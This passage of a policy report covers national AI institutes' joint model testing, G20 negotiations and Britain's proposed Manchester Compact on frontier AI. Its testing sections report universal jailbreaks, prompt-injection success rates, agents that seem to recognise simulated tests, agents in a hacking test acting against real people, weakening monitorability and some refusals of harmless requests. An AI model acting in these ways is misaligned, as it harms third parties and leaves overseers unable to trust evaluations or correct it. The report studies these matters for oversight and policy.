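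Bessent's protocol would mainly limit what others can obtain. Keeping models from terrorists would benefit every country, but the same rules could reduce the supply of open-weight models that hospitals, universities and small companies rely on. A smaller supply would affect India more than the United States or China, since India has fewer advanced models of its own, and India would have had no vote on what to restrict.

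A contact line between the US and China could also leave victims in other countries unwarned, just as secret sharing among allies could. The two governments could easily fix this by agreeing to warn any affected state.

Britain's AI Security Institute could at least offer technical advice on a deal. India has a large market and good relations with several blocs, but neither gives it a place in talks between Trump and Xi. China could give other developing countries a voice by bringing draft terms to WAICO's Council before agreeing to them with the United States, but it has not publicly offered to do so.

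## Shared testing by national AI institutes

The coalition that executives proposed in Évian, the leaders' appeal in September and the Paris declaration all depend on someone who can examine a frontier model and report what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already do this work. They also belong to an international network whose members run joint tests, and the results of those tests show that careful testers can easily get different answers about the same model.

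### What the two institutes do

Britain set up its institute, AISI, in 2023. Its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In about two years, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards.

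Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute also try to defeat AI systems' safeguards, and they found a way around them in every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. This is progress, though several hours would not put off a determined attacker.

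CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

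Developers often provide CAISI with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards or none, because safeguards can hide abilities that testers need to measure, such as how much the model can reveal about pathogens. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across the government. NIST says the agreements help officials understand both the models' abilities and "the state of international AI competition." A foreign government that relied on CAISI's results would have to consider that the office also studies how far ahead American companies are.

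### Testing by consent

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. The American agreements are voluntary, like the early access that Executive Order 14409 invites developers to offer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain created its institute but held back from regulating frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised such regulation but had not introduced it by July 2025, and in June 2026 it still preferred to rely on existing regulators.

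Companies have good reasons to agree to testing. Government experts know things about weapons and hostile states that companies don't, and a test may find a flaw before criminals do. Since June 2026, American developers also know that the Commerce Department can cut off their foreign customers. But a company that can refuse a test can also bargain over which version the testers get, how long they have it and what they may publish. Semafor reported in a September 2026 headline that Anthropic had skirted a British safety review.

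The British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and late that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Political support has been less steady. In a September 2025 technology deal, the two governments promised a closer partnership between the institutes, but the United States suspended the deal that December. The institutes still meet through the international network, where CAISI, the American institute, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026).

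### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. More than $11 million for research on AI-generated content was also announced at the meeting (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

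At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members agreed to change the network's mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The British and American institutes had each removed "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network now describes its job as improving the science of testing so that businesses and governments can adopt AI with confidence.

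Britain coordinates the network in 2026 and leads the drafting of its guidance. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that testers should state their purpose, disclose their methods, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. A regulator would need one to know what a score means for public safety.

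India is not a member of the network. It announced its own institute in January 2025, two months after the network's launch, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists only the ten founders as members. India's absence doesn't seem to reflect a dispute, since the network planned to meet at India's summit in February 2026. India's institute has no power over developers, but it has universities and language experts that would allow it to contribute.

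China is also outside the group of institutes, and one of its research bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has started a separate effort. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, the academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. If the two groups develop different tests, the US and Chinese governments could each cite credible results to support their own view of a model.

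### Three joint exercises

The network's members ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. They mostly used open-weight models, which an institute can run without asking the developer.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, Britain, Singapore | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea; some US input | The same nine, without the United States |
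| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models in the main tests, at least three of them open |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Subjects | Arithmetic, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against harmful requests; hacking | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking |

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute tested two models with requests about crime, privacy and copyright, and with attempted jailbreaks. On average across languages, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's run, attempts to plant rogue instructions in a prompt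 worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The third exercise tested agents with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%.

Those figures include failures in which an agent did no harm, such as when it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. One agent did better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving private information. Canada's reviewers thought this was only because it was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected such models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

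The two exercises covered Hindi and Telugu, two of India's main languages, but India's institute did not take part. Singapore's institute handled the Hindi tests, and the agents passed about 37% of tasks, three percentage points lower than in English. In the second exercise, one native speaker reviewed the Telugu answers, and one model replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts. India could have supplied more reviewers, as well as prompts that people there would write.

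### How the instructions change the score

In the first exercise, the American institute scored Llama at 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while the British institute scored it at 94.8% and Singapore's at 89.9%. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to the software that extracted the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

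For SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some questions that can't be answered from the text, the three teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the differences affected the results.

| Institute | Examples in the prompt | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

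The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer that the model gives. If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore without anyone having made an error.

The right prompt depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital wants to know how a model performs with ordinary instructions, while a security agency wants to know the most a skilled attacker could get out of it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first best-practice guide, recommends always marking answers the same way but allows testers to adapt their prompts to each model when they want its best performance. This is sensible, but it means an institute with more time and better engineers will tend to find more dangerous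 abilities.

### Who marks the answers

Testers often use another AI model to grade thousands of answers. In the second exercise, this automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. Many of the answers it wrongly graded as safe began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

In Japan's detailed results, human reviewers examined 400 of one model's answers and found 81 unacceptable. The automated judge caught 41 of those and missed 40, and it did not reject any acceptable answers. An institute that relied on the judge would report that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, while one that used human reviewers would report about 80%.

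Automated judges and humans disagreed more about agents. One of the two judges differed from humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The report also gives two figures for one agent's pass rate in English, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's.

Human reviewers also apply their own standards and their countries' laws. In one case, Vij and colleagues found that French and English reviewers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection but disagreed over whether the details would be useful to a wrongdoer. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there. The copyright lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain, so the same answer could be harmless in Canada but help someone break the law in Britain.

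### Settings, attempts and broken tests

The hacking tests in the third exercise used two open models, called E and F, and two sets of puzzles in which an agent searches a computer system for hidden text. Model E solved about 67.5% of one set and 10.5% of the other, a far larger difference than changing any setting produced.

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 also lowered Model E's average score on the easier puzzles by about 39%, but barely changed Model F's. The report's closing advice swaps the two models, so a tester who read only the ending would adjust the wrong one. Some failures were unrelated to ability. One puzzle told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to that error.

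The number of attempts can change a test's conclusion. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some tries but not on others. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* is 20%, ten tries give about an 89% chance of at least one success. One institute could therefore truthfully report a 20% success rate while another reported 89% for the same model. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

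CAISI's researchers reportedly admired the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, while British testers reportedly got around them. These reports may be consistent, because safeguards can be stronger than those of any rival and still fail against an expert with enough time.

### When a model suspects a test

Better prompts and marking will not help if a model detects that it is being tested. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One task required an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly.

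Such remarks do not prove that a model changed its behaviour because of the test. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Ten institutes that ran the same recognisable test could then all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Common tests make results easier to compare across the network, but models may come to recognise them, especially if the questions are public and end up in training data. Institutes could keep some tests secret and share only the results, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the work. They could also compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they would need more data from companies to do so.

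More realistic tests should be harder to recognise as tests, but they can also be dangerous. The British institute gave agents internet access in a hacking test to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1 it could resume most of its testing. The precautions were necessary, but they may also make the environment look more like a test.

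Investigators can sometimes learn what an agent was trying to do from its written reasoning. But on December 2, 2026, the British institute, AISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening in the models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that report, that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Institutes may therefore have less evidence to draw on when they disagree about why a model behaved well.

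### What a test result cannot decide

Shared testing can still give governments comparable evidence. After the three teams corrected their arithmetic results, their scores were within 1.6 points of one another. If governments agreed in advance on the model version, tasks, number of attempts and marking method, they could at least argue about the same facts. The first guide does not cover how to test agents, safeguards or a model's tendencies, or how to interpret results. The network plans to address agents next.

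A test score doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. If two institutes agree that a model helps a novice complete 30% of the steps towards making a pathogen, one government may consider that intolerable, while another may think that controls on laboratory supplies are enough. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat their results as evidence that a system was safe or fit for release.

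The institutes also cannot stop a release. Even the order that took Fable 5 offline came from the commerce secretary, not CAISI's testers.

### Microsoft's case for compulsory tests

In December 2026, Microsoft, which already had a voluntary agreement with CAISI, proposed mandatory government testing before release for the models that define the frontier (*AI Safety Can't Wait*, 2026). This testing would supplement companies' own tests and checks by independent experts, and the results would inform decisions about what may proceed and under which safeguards. Microsoft also wants countries to align their test methods, standards of evidence and qualifications for testers, run joint exercises, and accept one another's assessments where their requirements and methods are equivalent.

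The plan would fix the most obvious weakness of the present system, which is that developers can refuse testing. It could still be a good idea even though it would also benefit Microsoft, by binding its rivals to a duty it already largely accepts and sparing it from repeating the same tests in every country.

Limiting compulsory testing to frontier models would spare most start-ups, since few train such models. This partly answers critics of regulation, who will say that compulsory testing delays useful products and protects large companies that can afford it. But somebody has to define the frontier and keep updating the definition as models improve. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements while building on standards already emerging in industry. A government short of its own experts could easily end up adopting the companies' tests.

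A legal duty to submit models for testing would also give the testing government more power. After the June export controls, foreign customers have reason to fear that the US government could use a compulsory review to keep a model for Americans. Published criteria and deadlines would reduce that risk. The law would still not cover Chinese developers, and users could still download untested open-weight models from abroad.

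Once a release depends on a score, companies will dispute the prompts, the marking and the number of attempts, and the joint exercises suggest that their objections will often be reasonable. Regulators could reduce these disputes by requiring a range of tests and an explained judgement instead of a single pass mark. They would also have to keep testing after release. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a Brookings forum in July favoured continuous assessment because models and their uses change.

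Mutual recognition would most help countries that cannot test every frontier model themselves, but developers might take their models to the institute that is easiest to satisfy. Britain could help set the common standard through the network it coordinates and the international compact it hopes to negotiate. India would benefit from other countries' results, but it will have little influence over whether those tests cover the languages and uses that matter to Indians unless it joins the network or builds a comparable testing programme.

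## The G20 under the American and British presidencies

Britain plans to negotiate its compact in the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. The United States, China, India and Russia all belong, so a G20 agreement could cover nearly all frontier development without needing the consent of all 193 UN member states. But members adopt texts by consensus, and the G20 cannot enforce them. The presidency changes every year, and the United States, which holds it in 2026, will hand it to Britain at the leaders' summit in Miami in December.

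### Washington's request

On September 1, 2026, Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios hosted the opening of a two-day G20 meeting in North Carolina. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create any new institutions to govern AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

The official did not propose alternative rules. This position is easy to defend in a forum that needs consensus, because a government that wants nothing new only has to withhold its agreement.

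The administration argued, as Vance and Kratsios had in Paris and New Delhi, that regulation would hold the technology back. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the White House is also wary of any measure that could make American firms lose ground to Asian rivals. That is a fair objection to a rule that binds only American companies, but it is weaker against a G20 rule, since China is a member and would have to agree to it too.

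Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Their attendance is poor evidence that they agreed with the American hosts. Three weeks later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards and rapid incident reporting. His two appearances are compatible, because a company can want shared standards without wanting a new body to enforce them, but they suggest that the industry's support for the American position was narrower than the guest list implied.

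Canada planned to argue the opposite, that governments have to weigh innovation against safety and public trust. The Chinese embassy left open whether its government would send anyone. The EU had less at stake, because its AI Act was already in force and the Americans were objecting to new bodies.

The G20's history is awkward for Washington. Its leaders created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the global financial crisis. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

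No agreed passage on AI for the Miami summit appears to have been made public by December 5. The wording matters to Britain because governments cite G20 language when they act at home, even though it isn't binding. If the leaders discourage new oversight bodies, Britain will begin its presidency having just accepted a text it may want to work around. Britain would probably be better off if they said nothing on the subject.

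### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on July 20, 2026. In September, he said that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

He told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency and safety. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that his model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then put them into effect at home. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that America would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

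Burnham became more specific and more worried on November 30, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he reads aloud parts of a letter he had received on November 29 from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

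The most extreme version of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham told the committee that the prospect had come much closer in recent months. He said Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack that month had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, but the investigation was continuing.

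UK Prime Minister Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city that will host the 2027 summit. He is asking other governments to support it, but none has agreed to it yet, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

### The four guardrails

The government's own text, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), gives each of the four guardrails a single clause. No clause specifies what a signatory would have to do, so readers have to infer the duties from the wording and from Burnham's evidence.

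**Human intervention.** The first guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This combines three abilities. Nobody can yet guarantee that a frontier model will do what its makers want, so a government could not honestly promise it. A government could require developers to monitor their models and have a tested way of shutting them down. Companies that signed the Paris declaration in November had already promised a shutdown mechanism for models they control. Monitoring may be harder to promise. Two days after Burnham's evidence, the British institute reported that models were becoming more difficult to monitor.

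Under the guardrail on transparency and incident reporting, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. A state would need to define an incident, set a deadline and choose an authority to receive the reports. Burnham has not said what the deadline should be. One possible model is Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give organisations 24 hours to report a serious cyberattack. The guardrail would fill a real gap, because private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails (Chatham House, 2026).

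**Independent safety checks.** Independent experts would check whether developers were managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". There, they could see dangerous behaviour during training and internal use, which a test shortly before release would miss. But most of these companies are American, and in June, Lutnick's order treated showing Anthropic's models to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A British expert based in San Francisco could therefore need permission from the US government to do the job.

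**AI for good.** The public should be able to trust that AI is "a force for good, not harm". The aim is to build AI that helps scientists and doctors, and to deny it to people who would misuse it. Burnham said developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". This principle is the vaguest of the four and perhaps the most divisive, because someone has to decide who the good actors are and because it fits badly with the open-weight models that China promotes abroad.

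All four guardrails are useful, but none sets a limit. Burnham spoke of drawing a line in the sand because AI might soon improve itself without human control. Yet a company could fully automate its research and still comply with every guardrail if it reported the risks, gave the experts access and could still intervene. In September, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey had gone further, calling for a global treaty to pause work on super-intelligent AI and for a new international safety agency.

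### Legal force and timetable

The government has not described the compact as a treaty. If it takes the usual form of a G20 agreement, it will be a political promise, which a member could sign in Manchester and then not act on. Any binding duties would come from laws that each member passes afterwards, as they did under the 2008 model.

The American and British positions are less directly opposed than the September speeches suggested.

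| | American position for 2026 | British plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid new constraints on AI | Keep people in control of frontier AI |
| New international bodies | Opposed | None proposed so far |
| Common standards | None proposed | Four guardrails, with technical standards to follow |
| Checks on developers | Left to each member | Independent experts, possibly inside companies |
| Main date | Miami summit, December 2026 | Manchester summit, November 2027 |

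Washington asked the G20 not to create new bodies, and Burnham has not asked for one. Existing institutes could do the checking. He also seems to have chosen his words with Trump in mind, telling the committee that he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he spoke of guardrails, so that everyone would be "talking the same language". This leaves some room for a deal, but Trump objects to more than new institutions. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. A US president who took that view of incident reporting could block it even if it required no new body.

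The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Burnham hopes that members will agree the compact in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. He may well be right, given the UN panel's finding that AI agents are improving quickly. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks that the timetable could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

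The schedule looks optimistic compared with 2008. G20 leaders acted quickly then because the crisis had already hurt most of their countries, and national bank regulators had the legal powers to carry out what the leaders agreed. Most G20 members have no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. Some would have to create one after the summit, which could easily delay the compact's practical effects until 2028 or later.

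### Britain as an honest broker

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" on AI because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. At the UN, he also cited Britain's work with "emerging powers like India and Brazil", its seat on the Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth.

A country that can explain what a test result means has something to contribute even if it builds no leading models. Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and other governments take its institute's work seriously. Burnham has offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries and to help developers with independent evaluations.

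Britain's most serious weakness as a broker is its dependence on American models. In June, the British government lobbied for an exemption from the export controls and did not get one. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said that Britain has "special access to American AI models" through the institute, which is partly why the government would want to "remain in lock step with the United States". Jones was urging the government to sign the Norwegian and Finnish appeal for stronger oversight, so he had no reason to make excuses for the government. If he is right, the United States can pressure Britain by threatening the access that makes British expertise valuable.

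Britain also has close security ties with the United States. Burnham called Britain "America's closest ally" in the UN speech in which he offered to bring a divided world together. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure but gave no further detail. Two weeks before he proposed the compact, Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which a Chinese state newspaper condemned.

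The G20 also needs Russia's consent, and Russia has its own reasons for distrust. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) accused Russian agencies of using "every means at their disposal" to spread disinformation. The accusation may be entirely justified, but a neutral mediator would not speak this way.

A broker does not have to be neutral, however. An ally that Trump listens to might get more out of Washington than a neutral country could, and Beijing might find that useful. Burnham met Trump on the day of the speech and had said he would reassure the president that Britain would take a measured approach. But for this to work, China has to believe that Britain would press the United States for concessions as well as carry its messages. So far there is little public evidence that Britain has pressed Washington over AI, apart from the failed request it made in June on its own behalf.

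### British law on frontier AI

Britain is asking other governments for AI rules that it has not made at home. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a UK Parliament committee that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well" and has very few rules on developing, hosting, selling or buying it.

The British government was preparing a frontier AI bill two years ago. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that a strong British law would be a form of international governance. Other countries could copy it, and companies might adapt their practices everywhere to comply with it, which they called a "London Effect". The law would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep a power to act directly in emergencies against companies whose systems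 could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain.

The bill was never introduced, and the present government is in no hurry to introduce one. At the governing Labour Party's 2026 conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this does not amount to a ban on developing the model.

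Even a real ban on training would do little to make Britain safer. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London for copying its pictures, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The models that worry Burnham also come from abroad, and British hospitals and companies use them over the internet.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government replied on November 20 by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill, for which the government has no timetable.

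The British government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, increase fines, and let ministers add further requirements. These protections are sensible, but they put the burden on the organisations that attackers target. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The latest budget provided £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

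The case for waiting is that Britain is a medium-sized market. If it acted alone, a developer might release its models there late or not at all, and companies would face one more set of rules. But waiting weakens Britain's bargaining position with the same companies. Koopman reports that Anthropic declined to give the AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. Officials then told developers that they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate. That threat is weak because the prime minister has said that the law must wait for an agreement due in a year's time.

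Britain could avoid this by passing a short law now, covering only incident reports and access for testing, and leaving the rest until after Manchester. The law would also give Burnham an answer to the obvious question from any government he asks to sign.

### Politico's doubts

Politico analyzed the plan's chances on December 4. According to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos, Burnham has very little time to reconcile American reservations, China's ambitions, disagreements within the British government and warnings from technology companies. Britain's first task as G20 chair will be to get consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI.

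Some of the doubts at home concern Burnham himself. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and said it was unthinkable how much more serious the subject had become in four months. Colleagues who know more about technology mocked the remark on WhatsApp. He seems to deserve credit for changing his mind after new evidence, but he came to the subject so recently that he will depend heavily on his officials in such technical negotiations. He has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and this might help settle the disagreements among his ministers.

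Enikos calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" in its headline, which suggests a likely fallback. If the G20 cannot reach consensus, Britain could publish the compact and invite members to sign it individually. Like the Paris declaration, the resulting agreement might lack a major power such as the United States, China or India.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies signed a separate British text within days of Burnham's evidence. King Charles III had invited people from the industry and elsewhere to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs conferences on relations with the United States, drafted ten principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories, and none of those five is Chinese.

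The companies promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep them under human control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. A charity drafted them, and a king with no power to make policy convened the talks, so it is hard to see who would enforce them.

A pledge like this differs from an agreement between states mainly in whom it can reach. A company can promise only for itself, and its next chief executive may drop the promise. Governments can pass laws that apply to every developer in their markets and fine those that disobey. But a company can start keeping a pledge immediately, while an agreement between states may wait years for legislation. The Dumfries principles could therefore be useful during 2027 if the signatories published evidence of what they had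 changed, though nothing in LaCasse's account suggests that they are required to.

The White House has been more specific about dates. Its AI task force and the leading developers agreed on deadlines for parts of the "morally binding" commitment that the companies signed in September. The companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by December 31, 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by January 31, 2027. It is unknown what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

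Those dates may help Burnham more than the principles do. By the time Britain takes up its plan, the largest American developers should already have outside evaluators at the Trump administration's request. Britain could ask the G20 to adopt that practice as a common standard. Washington would find it harder to call independent checks a globalist scheme if American companies already accepted them at home.

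### Whether middle powers can act together

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. That need is hard to dispute for any rule on how developers build frontier models. The two governments have authority over nearly all the companies concerned, and each is unlikely to restrain its own while the other's continue unrestrained.

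Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. An earlier paper from the institute, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), proposes strategies for using and shaping AI in line with national interests. One is for a country to specialise by looking for a niche in the supply chain, concentrating its investment in one or two areas, and trading what it is good at for guaranteed long-term access to a company's advanced models or computing power.

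Britain could specialise in testing. India might offer its languages, its engineers and a very large number of users. But a company can guarantee only what its government allows. No contract with Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 running in London in June, because the company had to obey the order. Middle powers would also need a promise from Washington, and they would be more likely to get one if they asked together.

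*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) similarly argues for small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths, since none of them can be completely independent in AI. Members of such a group could use the same tests, accept each other's results and bar public bodies from buying a model whose developer had not reported its incidents. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil and the EU's members in the G20 would together be a market that no American company would want to lose.

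The obstacle is that these countries also compete for American favour. Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. Brookings notes that middle powers fall back on groups convened by Washington when they haven't built their own, citing Japan and South Korea, which joined Pax Silica early. Each government has a reason to make its own deal with Washington, as India did in June, and every separate deal weakens the others' bargaining position.

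Britain would have to choose how openly to organise such a group. The group would give Britain an alternative if the G20 talks failed, but organising it could also make Trump suspect that Britain was organising opposition to the United States while acting as a neutral mediator.

### India's response

India does not appear to have responded publicly to the Manchester Compact by early December. Burnham named India at the UN as a country that Britain works with, but that does not show what India thinks of his plan.

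At the G7 in June, Modi asked for common standards and testing frameworks, and for broad access to frontier models. The first three guardrails fit the request for standards and testing reasonably well. India would also gain from the offer to share the British institute's expertise, because its own institute has little experience with frontier models. But India stayed out of both the September appeal for mandatory testing and the Paris declaration, so it may object if independent checks become compulsory.

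Access to models could be the larger problem. Burnham has so far said nothing about guaranteeing it, and his fourth guardrail would keep models from "bad actors" without saying who decides which actors are bad. A government that lost Fable 5 overnight because of one American official's letter will want that specified. If Britain added a promise that no member would cut off another without notice and published reasons, it would give India a strong reason to sign but Washington a new reason to refuse.

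## Checking compliance and reconciling conflicting laws

Britain's proposed compact asks governments to promise incident reports and independent checks on developers. Each signatory would want to verify that the others were keeping those promises. Verification is much easier for some rules than for others, as three examples show: reporting serious incidents, testing a model before release, and keeping the computing used to train a model within an agreed limit.

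### Whether companies report their incidents

A state that enforces a reporting rule has to look for incidents that nobody reported. Company records are the most informative evidence. Logs of an AI agent's actions and staff messages about them can show when a company learned of a problem and how serious it thought the problem was. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers keep incident records for at least five years, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company could evade the reporting rule by not looking closely at an odd result, or by classifying it as too minor to report. The logs may contain customers' data and details of security holes, so companies have a fair reason to limit who reads them.

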